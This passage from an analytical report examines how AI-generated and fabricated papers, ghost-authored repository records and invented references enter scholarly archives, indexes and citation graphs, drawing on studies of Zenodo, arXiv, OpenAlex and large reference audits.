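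The last row, which covers six of the 5,077 papers, comes closest to what "AI-generated paper" means in this report. None of the six disclosed any use of AI. She looked up 18 other papers from 2025 by the same senior authors, and Pangram labelled only two of them fully human, so heavy use seems to be concentrated in a few laboratories. Less selective venues probably receive more AI-generated papers. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) reports an analysis by Pangram's makers of about 19,000 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. More than half the text was AI-generated in 9% of them, and several hundred were AI-generated throughout. Reviewers may have rejected many of these submissions, though.

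### Paper-mill templates and open datasets

Paper mills were producing fake research on a large scale before chatbots existed. They work quickly by reusing template sentences and changing only the gene, the disease or the drug. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise these templates in titles and abstracts. They trained it on 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected paper-mill products and the same number of presumably genuine papers.

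The classifier flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022.

Some flagged papers are genuine. In tests, the classifier caught 87% of known paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine ones. If 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers came from mills, it would flag 87 of those and 36 of the 900 genuine papers, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong. At these error rates, the 9.87% of papers it flagged would imply a true share of about 7%. In a second test, the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine papers, and at that rate the true share would be about 10%.

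Both error rates may be too low, because many of the genuine papers in the tests came from elite journals or from Nordic countries with no recorded paper-mill retractions. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary honest papers, those mistakes alone could account for the whole total. That seems unlikely, since it flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, well before the first reports of paper mills, but writing styles have changed since then. Scancar and colleagues warn that a flag does not show misconduct, only that a person should look more closely.

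The flagged papers also provide little information about AI. Their number peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then fell slightly. Publishers may have acted against paper mills, PubMed (the index the study used) may not have listed all the recent papers yet, or mills may have dropped their old templates once a chatbot could write fresh text for every customer. In the last case, the classifier would be missing more mill papers just as the mills turned to AI.

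In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured the growth of suspected paper-mill products. They combined several expert lists, including the tortured-phrase papers, into a collection of 32,786 products. The number per year doubled every 1.5 years, while total scientific output doubled every 15. They also linked papers that shared duplicated images and found 2,213 papers in 20 large clusters. Papers within a cluster tended to appear around the same time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if mills place them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of the papers in these clusters.

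A list of suspected papers grows when fraud increases, but also when more people look for it. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection effort could distort their trend. They project the trend forward from 2020, so the doubling time describes growth before ChatGPT and doesn't measure how much chatbots have added.

The best evidence of a change since then comes from open health datasets, which many formulaic papers use. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 such datasets for growth in the number of papers beyond earlier trends, especially where the mix of authors' countries had shifted and titles had become formulaic. Nine datasets fitted the pattern, including UK Biobank, the US nutrition survey NHANES and FAERS, a database of reported drug side effects.

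OpenAlex listed 23,005 papers from 2025 that used these nine datasets, three times the 7,655 from 2022. The 2025 count was 11,577 higher than a statistical forecast based on the earlier trend. Growth was fastest in China, where the number of papers reached 4.2 times its 2022 level, compared with 1.9 times elsewhere.

The timing fits AI-assisted production, and Spick and colleagues argue that AI is part of the cause. But the surplus of 11,577 papers is a statistical estimate, so nobody can identify which papers make it up. Some are surely honest work by people who found a useful dataset, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Others may report chance correlations picked from many tries. The method also misses formulaic papers on any dataset where the number of papers hasn't jumped.

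### From telltales to unsupported claims

A search for chatbot remarks left in papers finds only those whose authors were careless enough to leave them in. The 139 papers from Google Scholar would imply about 1,400 AI-generated papers in all if one in ten contained one of the two phrases, and 139,000 if one in a thousand did. Nobody knows the real rate, and it changes as authors learn to search for the phrases and newer models stop producing them, so a falling count might only mean that people have become more careful. The search does establish a minimum, but only because people first removed the mistaken hits. A search for the recurring invented author names that Maiberg (2026) describes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* has the same limitation.

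Estimating how many AI-assisted papers make unsupported claims requires a second unknown number, the share of AI-assisted papers whose claims lack support. Papers with leftover chatbot text are a poor guide to that share. Someone who overlooks a chatbot's apology in the middle of a paragraph probably didn't check the results either, so these papers are likely to be worse than AI-assisted papers in general. Word counts have the opposite problem, since most of the papers they pick up may be sound. Checking the claims in a random sample of papers against the evidence would give a better estimate, but it is slow and expensive. Audits of reference lists check only whether cited works exist, which is easier to verify.

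Output has probably grown as well. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that researchers posted more preprints after they started using language models, about 36% more on arXiv and 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv. Neither this increase nor the low cost of machine-written papers shows that there are more unsupported papers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, do not treat a demonstration of what AI can do as evidence of how often people do it.

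The first premise is therefore only partly established. Unsupported papers enter the literature in large numbers. The publisher Wiley alone retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers after it bought the publisher Hindawi. AI-assisted papers enter in even larger numbers. Papers that are both unsupported and written by a model certainly exist, but investigators have identified only hundreds of likely cases. We can infer that the true number is probably much higher, because a careful author can easily avoid every one of these detection methods.

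There is the least evidence about the repositories where contamination would be easiest. The cancer study covered journal articles, and preprints made up only 1.8% of the PubMed Central papers. The migraine paper on Zenodo would be in neither collection. It has no tortured phrases or chatbot remarks, and it uses no open dataset. A detector might flag it as machine-written but could not show that the trial never took place.

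## Repositories, DOIs and the limits of removal

The second premise is that unsupported papers stay in archives once uploaded, and that indexes list them. Repositories do remove papers, sometimes hundreds at a time. But the DOI remains after the file is removed, and so do copies of the description, and often of the text, in places the repository doesn't control.

### What remains after a removal

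If a repository removes a document, the DOI should still lead to a page, called a tombstone, that identifies the document and gives the reason for its removal. A DOI is permanent only in this sense. Its permanence doesn't depend on the document's quality, so the DOI of the migraine paper works as well as the DOI of a real trial.

Zenodo changed its deletion process in December 2025. According to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025), depositors can delete their own records within 30 days of publication without asking anyone. After that they must give a reason and wait for Zenodo's staff to review it, because other people may have cited the record by then. Zenodo leaves a tombstone in either case.

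A tombstone can warn readers only if they can see it. KCWorks, another repository, instructs its moderators in its *Content Moderation* guide to choose a public tombstone even when they delete spam. The page then shows the title, the authors and a reason for the removal. If a moderator chooses the "hidden" setting instead, the DOI leads to an error page, and readers can't tell a withdrawn fabrication from a broken link.

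Programs that work from a downloaded copy of the metadata never visit the tombstone. DataCite (2026) publishes a yearly file describing every findable DOI registered with it (108 million by the end of 2025) and gives its members a new file each month. Crossref also publishes a yearly file, and the 2026 edition has nearly 180 million records. If Zenodo registers a record in 2025 and deletes it in 2026, the record's description stays in every copy of DataCite's 2025 file.

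Smaller copies that hold only metadata also circulate. One, a dataset called *zenodo scraper* on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, contains the titles, authors and descriptions of Zenodo records as they stood in August 2026. A paper's description is often its abstract. The migraine paper's abstract would report the result of the invented trial, so the false claim could survive without the PDF. Training corpora that developers copied before the removal may also contain the full text.

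### The Ghost Couple study

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that someone can put AI-generated papers into a repository in bulk. Brzozowski and Chung investigated why the same few names tend to recur when language models invent experts. They had come across a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in models further trained on text from Anthropic's Claude. She appeared in five unrelated subjects, and a web search for her turned up many similar characters.

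Brzozowski and Chung then tested nine versions of Claude, ten versions of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini. They used 30 prompts to request a single fictional expert, for example a short biography of a researcher in marine biology, and another 30 to request two people, such as the co-authors of a paper. They also gave Claude and Gemini a third set requesting three people. Software extracted the names from the answers and counted how often each name and each combination occurred.

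| Model family | Favourite name | Highest share of answers with that name | Usual partner | Highest share of answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | None |

The Claude figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. By Sonnet 4.6, Elena Vasquez appeared in only about 6% of answers about a single expert, and the couple no longer appeared together. Brzozowski and Chung infer that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the names, but new training data could have had the same effect. With only 30 prompts, one answer also changes the result by more than three percentage points.

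The researchers then searched for the names and found 436 connected publication records on ResearchGate. Some real people are called Elena Vasquez, so the researchers looked for anyone with the stated name who worked in the stated field at the stated institution, and found nobody.

They also compared pages that paired two of the surnames the models use most with pages that paired ordinary surnames of similar origin, such as Ramirez in place of Vasquez. The ordinary pairs appeared on between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The models' pairs began at a similar level but reached 62 pages in April 2026. Surnames typical of each of the three companies' models rose sharply in December 2025, which suggests that whoever was producing the papers used several models.

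Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo by journal instead of by author. They used two journal titles that had appeared on papers by the invented authors, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title has an exact match in Crossref. Of the 1,661 records returned, six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had real DOIs that Zenodo had registered with DataCite. Brzozowski and Chung classify these as ghost-authored records, meaning deposited documents whose named authors do not exist.

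A mismatch between two dates exposed the uploads. Depositors enter the publication date, but DataCite's server records when each DOI is registered, and depositors can't change that timestamp. The entered dates ran from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the records were registered in March or April 2026.

Brzozowski and Chung call the gap between the two dates proof of deliberate backdating, but a gap alone isn't suspicious, since a researcher who deposits a 2021 article in 2026 should enter 2021. These records are suspicious because none of them links to a publisher's version, whereas the genuine deposits of published articles in the search did. They also arrived at about 25 a day for sixty days, after one or two a month through 2025, so a script almost certainly uploaded them.

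The reported monthly totals, 991 for March and 666 for April, add up to 1,657, which is two more than the whole collection even before counting the earlier uploads. The study does not explain the discrepancy, which is far too small to affect the finding.

Both "journals" have working websites that host PDFs. The sites display serial numbers that belong to real journals, according to the study, and their own DOIs do not resolve. Brzozowski and Chung see the Zenodo uploads as an upgrade of this older scheme, because the same kind of paper now comes with a working DOI.

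The authors' names are weaker evidence that the papers are machine-made than the study's title suggests. Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author, appeared on 77 papers, less than 5% of the collection. None of the other frequent names matched a name that the tested models favoured. Eight Italian-sounding names appeared on exactly 17 papers each, which looks like a program working through a list. The case for machine generation therefore depends mostly on the bulk uploading and the false journals. The study didn't test the papers' findings, but each record falsely claims that a journal published the paper.

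By May 2026, Semantic Scholar listed none of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung concluded that the contamination had not yet spread. They report no genuine paper that cites one of the records, but they don't describe looking for one. They describe checking the lists of papers that cite the real work referenced in the ghost-authored papers, and those lists did not yet include the ghost-authored papers. The study shows that such records can enter an archive in bulk and stay there for at least several weeks, but not that anyone has read or used them.

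Semantic Scholar does not exclude papers just because their authors are invented. It listed two papers by "Elara Voss", one with a legitimate DOI from a conference in North Macedonia. The Zenodo records were only one or two months old when Semantic Scholar was checked, so a later check might find some of them there.

Brzozowski told Maiberg that these names may soon stop pointing to particular models, because text containing them is spreading across the web and into the training data of other models.

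### Which indexes take in repository records

OpenAlex now includes DataCite's records. LaLIST's *DataCite metadata is now integrated in OpenAlex* (2025) relayed the announcement of this change in October 2025, when OpenAlex had more than 92 million DataCite DOIs. In November 2025, OpenAlex added over 190 million works. According to OpenAlex's *xpac*, these include everything in DataCite and the contents of thousands of repositories.

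OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* explains that searches leave out those 190 million works unless the user asks for them, because many have little more than a title and an identifier. Including them, the index has over 510 million works.

But this filter mainly hides old records. According to OpenAlex's guide for repositories, a record that arrived after the November 2025 change and matches no known work has gone straight into the default catalogue. Repositories used to supplement what OpenAlex got from Crossref and publishers, but OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*, a notice from February 2026, calls them "first-class sources" from which it creates new works directly. An ordinary search may therefore miss a genuine thesis deposited years ago but would show a migraine paper uploaded today.

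The ghost-authored records arrived in March and April 2026, after the change. If OpenAlex processed them as its guide describes, it added them to its default catalogue as new works, because it treats a paper whose only DOI comes from a repository as a separate work. Brzozowski and Chung report checking Semantic Scholar, but not OpenAlex, for the 1,655 records, so their result doesn't establish whether the records have reached a major index.

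Other services copy data from OpenAlex, on schedules that range from daily to monthly. OpenAlex's guide lists the library search system Primo and the databases Scopus, Web of Science and Dimensions. Some of these have their own rules about what to cover and use the data only to add details, such as whether a free copy exists, so a record in OpenAlex will not automatically become a record in Scopus. Corrections in OpenAlex reach each service only at its next update.

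*How does Zenodo deal with spam?* explains that Zenodo can stop search engines from indexing uploads from users it doesn't yet trust, and can limit how those uploads appear in search results. This could keep a doubtful paper out of Google, but not necessarily out of indexes that work from DOI metadata. All 1,655 ghost-authored records had active DOIs at DataCite in May 2026.

### Zenodo's rule on AI-generated content

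Zenodo's staff knew about the problem before the Ghost Couple study. *The dark corners of open science*, a September 2025 talk by Ioannidis and Gruenpeter (2025), listed AI-generated content, plagiarism and predatory journals among the things that "pollute the scholarly graph". Alex Ioannidis works at CERN, which runs Zenodo. Zenodo published its detailed policy on generative AI on 27 April 2026, near the end of the burst of ghost-authored uploads.

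*What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* requires people to have done the research behind every deposit. It allows AI for editing, translation, programming, data analysis and literature searches, as long as the depositor checks the results. It rules out papers produced just by prompting a model, surveys that amount to annotated bibliographies, and synthetic data presented as real. It also lists signs that count against a submission, such as invented references and internal contradictions.

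The ghost-authored records would break several of Zenodo's rules. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* also bans material from fake journals, as well as bulk deposits by publishers who want to avoid paying for DOIs.

Zenodo does not judge scientific quality, mainly because its moderators are not experts in the depositors' fields. No moderation team could assess clinical trials, seismology and ancient Greek poetry alike. Zenodo also worries that removing disputed claims too broadly would limit academic freedom, since a flawed or speculative idea can still be part of a scientific debate. If a disputed claim comes from real research, Zenodo may remove it or label it with links to peer reviews. Experts can also set up "communities" and choose which records to include in them.

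Moderators still have to decide whether any research took place, which is in principle easier than deciding whether the research is right. For the migraine paper, they could ask for the trial's registration number and the ethics committee's approval. But Zenodo publishes first and receives a very large number of uploads, so moderators probably depend on visible signs of carelessness, and a well-written fake with real references would show none of those listed.

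The rule also differs from a test for contamination because it depends on who did the research as well as whether the claims are supported. A theorem that an AI system found on its own would seem to fall outside Zenodo's scope, even with a computer-checked proof, though archives that welcome AI-written work might accept it.

### The Crimson Hexagonal Archive

On 19 June 2026 Zenodo closed the account behind the Crimson Hexagonal Archive and removed about 870 works. Nearly everything known about the case comes from *Loud Exclusion at Repository Scale* by Sharks (2026), the depositor, who has a stake in it. But Sharks quotes Zenodo's notice and marks each claim as observed, reported, inferred or unknown.

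The archive combined literature with research on how AI systems present texts. It included critical editions, long theoretical works, poems, and a dataset of 176 captured AI search answers that people had downloaded more than 1,000 times. Some of the writing appeared under invented authors, an open literary device in the tradition of the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa. The names on the ghost-authored records, by contrast, were meant to make the papers look genuine.

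Zenodo's notice, as Sharks quotes it, described the submissions as "substantially AI-generated without a verifiable research basis" and called the decision final. The public page gave a vaguer reason, that the content was out of scope for the repository.

Sharks doesn't dispute the rule but objects mainly that Zenodo gave one verdict on hundreds of very different works without saying which ones anyone had looked at. Sharks argues that using AI is not evidence that research is missing, and points to a doctorate in comparative literature and years of earlier work. The removal also took down art, music and writing by other contributors, who Sharks says received no warning.

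Parts of this objection are persuasive. A dataset of AI answers contains AI-generated text by definition, and Zenodo's policy allows such material when the depositor documents it as research on AI. The theoretical papers are harder to defend. Sharks defends them by pointing to their sources, their stated conditions for being proved wrong and a procedure in which several AI models criticised them. Such criticism may improve a paper, but it doesn't show that a person did the research. Zenodo hasn't published its reasoning for any individual work, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 870 works it had good grounds to remove.

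Sharks also collects complaints from other users. In February 2026, one user reported that Zenodo had blocked an account as spam and removed a paper on theoretical physics. These complaints are self-reported, but Zenodo admits that its software and moderators make mistakes. It also uses removed spam to train its classifier. Sharks hypothesizes that wrongful removals could therefore teach the software to reject similar work, but doesn't know whether Zenodo used the archive for training.

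Sharks recovered more than 1,060 DOIs for the 870 removed works, because each version of a work can have its own DOI. Some led to a tombstone with the citation details. Many others returned only a code meaning that the page was gone, with no title or explanation. Even a reader who reached a tombstone would have learned that the work was out of scope, but not that Zenodo doubted there was any research behind it.

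The text remained largely available after the removal. A blog already had the full text of 993 of the archive's deposits, about 3.4 million words. On the day of the removal, Sharks published a searchable registry of the works and a machine-readable file that matches the old Zenodo DOIs to the new locations. The site's instructions to web crawlers explicitly allow those that collect text for AI. A future model could easily be trained on the same works, which crawlers might now find more easily than before.

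The case is therefore mixed evidence for the second premise. Zenodo can remove hundreds of works from a single account at once, so deposits aren't necessarily permanent. But a depositor who wants the material to survive can get it back online the same day, and a poisoner would presumably prepare to do the same.

### arXiv's limits and suspensions

arXiv tries to stop more papers before they appear. Its requirement that computer science reviews and position papers pass peer review first dates from October 2025, when *Attention Authors* (2025) announced it. arXiv's explanation, which HKUST Library quotes, was that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. Ordinary research papers in computer science don't need prior acceptance, a point on which 404 Media had to correct its own first report.

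The rule may move some such papers to other repositories. The Stanford Digital Repository soon told Stanford's computer scientists that they could deposit the affected papers there and get a DOI immediately. These authors are identifiable members of a university, so their surveys may well be sound. But anyone can do the same at a repository that doesn't check affiliation.

In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, argued that readers can't trust anything in a paper if its authors haven't checked what the model wrote, 404 Media reported. According to heise online, arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, and a moderator must document the violation and arXiv must confirm it internally before the ban takes effect. Authors can appeal the decision.

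After the year is over, the announced penalty still requires authors to have each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv imposes this requirement in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three such papers. Co-authors usually share responsibility, but only if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main punishment to the collaboration and monitor or possibly suspend the person who submitted the paper.

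Researchers who study publication fraud welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who thought the measure would mostly affect paper mills and noted that honest authors could appeal. Others thought a one-year ban was too harsh for a first offence.

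A count of non-existent references had already implied that thousands of manuscripts containing them would reach arXiv every year. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University made the most practical objection, which is that if arXiv pursues every case, its staff must judge each one and deal with the appeals, but if it pursues only a few, authors have little reason to start checking their references. The workload is already heavy. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), submissions in September 2026 alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

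arXiv has software that looks for suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools are available but take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt. The high standard of evidence also limits what the bans can do. It protects honest authors from a detector's mistakes, but it also spares a careful fabricator who leaves no obvious traces.

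arXiv's monthly cap on submissions avoids judging papers at all. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Before AI, she explains, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. Besides the limit of two submissions a month, authors may have only three active at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi (2026) objects that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science can enter the record each month, even if researchers with AI tools are doing good work faster.

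The cap would slow someone who uploads 25 papers a day from one account, but a paper mill could spread its uploads over many accounts. Submissions rose again in the cap's first month, which suggests that very prolific authors account for only part of the growth, though one month is not much evidence. Authors whom arXiv limits or suspends can also upload the same files to Zenodo.

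## References to works that do not exist

The third premise is that unsupported AI-generated papers, or references like them, enter the citation graph. Most of the evidence comes from audits that check reference lists for citations to works that nobody wrote.

### How a model produces a reference

A language model that answers without looking up sources writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. References have rigid formats, and the leading names, journals and phrases of a field often occur together in training text, so a model can combine a real neurologist's name, a real journal on headaches and a plausible title into a reference for a migraine trial that never took place.

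Models cite famous papers more accurately, and *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) suggests that this is because those papers' details appear more often in the training text. A model can also get only part of a reference wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), each model tested produced about 12,000 computer science references from memory, and the authors' names were the least accurate part for every model.

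In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references matched no existing work. The share was 28% for references dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025, a year whose papers the models had had little chance to learn about. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, though Xu and colleagues used the models through an outside service that may not have activated their full search tools.

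These rates are a poor guide to how often such references end up in papers, since few authors ask for 30 references at once and use them all. They also depend on the test. About half of the references from OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in this one, but *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* reports unsuccessful attempts to make ChatGPT 5 invent a work outright. The model gave real works with extra words in the title, wrong authors or dead DOIs.

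Some AI research assistants are designed to avoid inventing references. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one method, in which the model cites each retrieved passage only by a code. Ordinary software then checks that the code exists and replaces it with the stored reference, so the model never writes an author's name. In a later test of 100 references, Tay, a librarian, found that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent one.

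### From a reference list to an index

An invented reference enters the scholarly record when an author copies it without looking for the work and the reviewers don't look either. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5% admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check reference lists thoroughly.

OpenAlex drops references to works it doesn't list, and Semantic Scholar appears to do the same. But if an index matches references too loosely, it may credit a citation of a nonexistent work to a real paper with a similar title.

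When Google Scholar can't find a cited work, it may still create an entry for the title and label it "CITATION". The entry has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link, and its details come from the papers that cite the work. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates an entry only after several papers cite a title, but the actual rule isn't known.

These entries are useful because scholars cite many real works that Google Scholar can't access, such as books that exist only in print. Tay's own blog posts have entries because researchers cited them. But an invented title gets the same label as a print-only book. The error can spread further on platforms where software turns each reference into a link to a library catalogue. A reader who follows the link may find what looks like a normal record and even an option to request the work from another library.

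One invented title has spread far in this way. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recalls that while editing a journal in December 2025, he read a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication" as one of his own papers. He had written about all three subjects and had published in the journal named, but he had never written that paper. A web search turned up another nonexistent version with the same title but a different year and journal, and with Nelli Piattoeva, a real colleague of his, as co-author.

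By the time Tay looked, the title had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tay thinks people may have made the first mistakes, perhaps by combining two real publications, but warns that the citing papers come from such poor sources that their dates may also be wrong.

Some of the later authors probably copied the reference from the earlier ones. But Spennemann (2026), who studied this case in *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (Digital Humanities Now), found that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two authors who ask a chatbot about data in schools could therefore get the same non-existent paper without seeing each other's work. In Xu and colleagues' test, models repeated some of their invented references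 from run to run, though less often than their correct ones.

Checking the title with a chatbot may not help. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and offered as proof a journal's web page that merely cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post exposing it.

### An audit of 111 million references

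*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far. It covers 2.5 million papers from 2020 or later, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN and PubMed Central. For PubMed Central, which holds mostly published journal articles, it uses a 10% random sample.

The team first searched for each cited title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording, and found 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that probably weren't academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extraction had garbled many of the remaining titles, and after the team cleaned these up and searched again, 1.54% were left. The team looked for those in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same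 title.

Some real works fail all of these searches because they are obscure or the software misread the title. Zhao and colleagues used the years before chatbots to estimate how often this happens. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as their method's normal error rate and counted only the excess as non-existent references. This gives an estimate for a whole collection but doesn't identify which references are invented.

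| Collection | References examined | Share non-existent, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These percentages are shares of references, so the share of papers with at least one non-existent reference is higher. Zhao and colleagues estimate that authors added 146,932 non-existent references to the four collections in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued through December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they had to scale the number up from the sample.

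The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors had by then started using AI to search for literature and compile references, as well as to polish text. Non-existent references were more common in fields and individual papers with more signs of AI writing (the correlation across arXiv's subfields was 0.44). Language models are therefore probably the main cause of the increase, although this evidence can't prove where any one reference came from.

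Few of these references seem to come from papers written entirely by a machine. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers cite real works nearly all the time, which suggests that their authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions and missed a bad one. Less experienced authors did this more often. Before 2023, arXiv authors who later cited non-existent works had published 62% fewer papers than comparable authors.

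The invented references tend to credit prominent people. When the named author was real, that person had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. This would be expected if models tend to generate the names that appear most often in their training data.

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts did not exist, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, and an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted still appeared on the site. Moderators weren't looking for these references, and arXiv had not yet introduced its one-year bans.

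Peer review removed few of the non-existent references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. That figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references may be to real but obscure works, which authors had no reason to remove.

The Google Scholar step counts an invented title as real if several papers cite it consistently. "Education governance and datafication", with its 43 citations, would very probably pass. The audit is therefore least able to detect the inventions that have spread furthest. Zhao and colleagues separately counted references that they couldn't tie to any real publication but that other papers in Google Scholar already cited. The share of these references has climbed steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of them will be real works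 that no index holds, so this isn't a count of widely copied inventions.

The estimate could also be too high, because the baseline assumes that authors after 2022 cited hard-to-find works about as often as before. If they began citing obscure reports or very new preprints more often, some of the excess references would be to real works. But Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they varied their method in several ways, and only a large shift in citing habits could explain an increase that appeared in four such different collections.

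### The audit in The Lancet

Topaz and colleagues (2026) published a second large audit as a letter to *The Lancet*. Topaz began the work after a chatbot inserted an invented reference into one of his own commentaries. He told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the references several times without noticing it, and that the journal's editor caught it.

The audit covers nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Topaz and colleagues looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, they searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed the reference as fabricated if none of the four had it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in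 published biomedical papers* (2026). A check of the results put precision at 91%, so roughly one in eleven of these references may be genuine.

Reports of the audit use two different units:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

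The widely quoted twelvefold rise refers to the right-hand column. Topaz and colleagues also found a higher rate in review articles, 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6 for other papers. In the interview with 林, these appear as numbers of references. That can't be right, because the audit found about 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers overall, which would require nearly all the papers to be reviews. The figures make sense as numbers of affected papers, for which the overall rate is 11.4.

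The audit found one fabricated reference in every 24,000 it checked. Even at the end of 2025, the rate works out at about 0.013%, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive in August 2025.

Most of this gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They checked only those with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, as HealthDay (2026) reported. A fabricated article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another article's identifier. Many fabricated references must have been excluded. The team did not estimate how many it had missed, according to Practical Neurology. The audit's figures are better evidence that the problem is growing than of how large it is.

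Of the 30 references checked in a 2025 cancer journal article, 18 were fabricated. Each fake fitted a narrow topic in urological surgery and was credited to real urologists. In another journal, 11 papers by the same two authors had 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects, which looks more like a paper mill than a careless researcher. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

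### Conference papers

Computer science conferences publish their papers openly, which makes them easy to audit. Besides testing models, Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of the papers' 2.2 million references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers. Of the invalid references, 603 could not be traced, and the other 136 pointed to real works but had seriously wrong details.

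The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Even before ChatGPT, people were citing works that nobody can find, although some of these may be internal reports or papers with restricted access.

Xu and colleagues found good evidence of copying. Sixteen papers cited the AugMix paper under the same wrong title, ending in "under data shift", and Google Scholar listed 220 citations for that title. The team traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. This shows that researchers copy references without comparing them with the paper, but the paper exists and no chatbot was involved. The team also traced another mistake from one leading paper to later ones that repeated it.

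Xu and colleagues also describe a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that exists only as a Google Scholar citation entry. The same group of researchers keeps citing it, but the journal never published it. Xu and colleagues suspect that it was an internal document. A paper made up by a group to collect citations would look much the same to outsiders.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. The 2021 papers contained no references to nonexistent works. In 2025, 13 of 353 papers contained a total of 38, though that count includes real works with reworded titles. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for references.

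### False alarms

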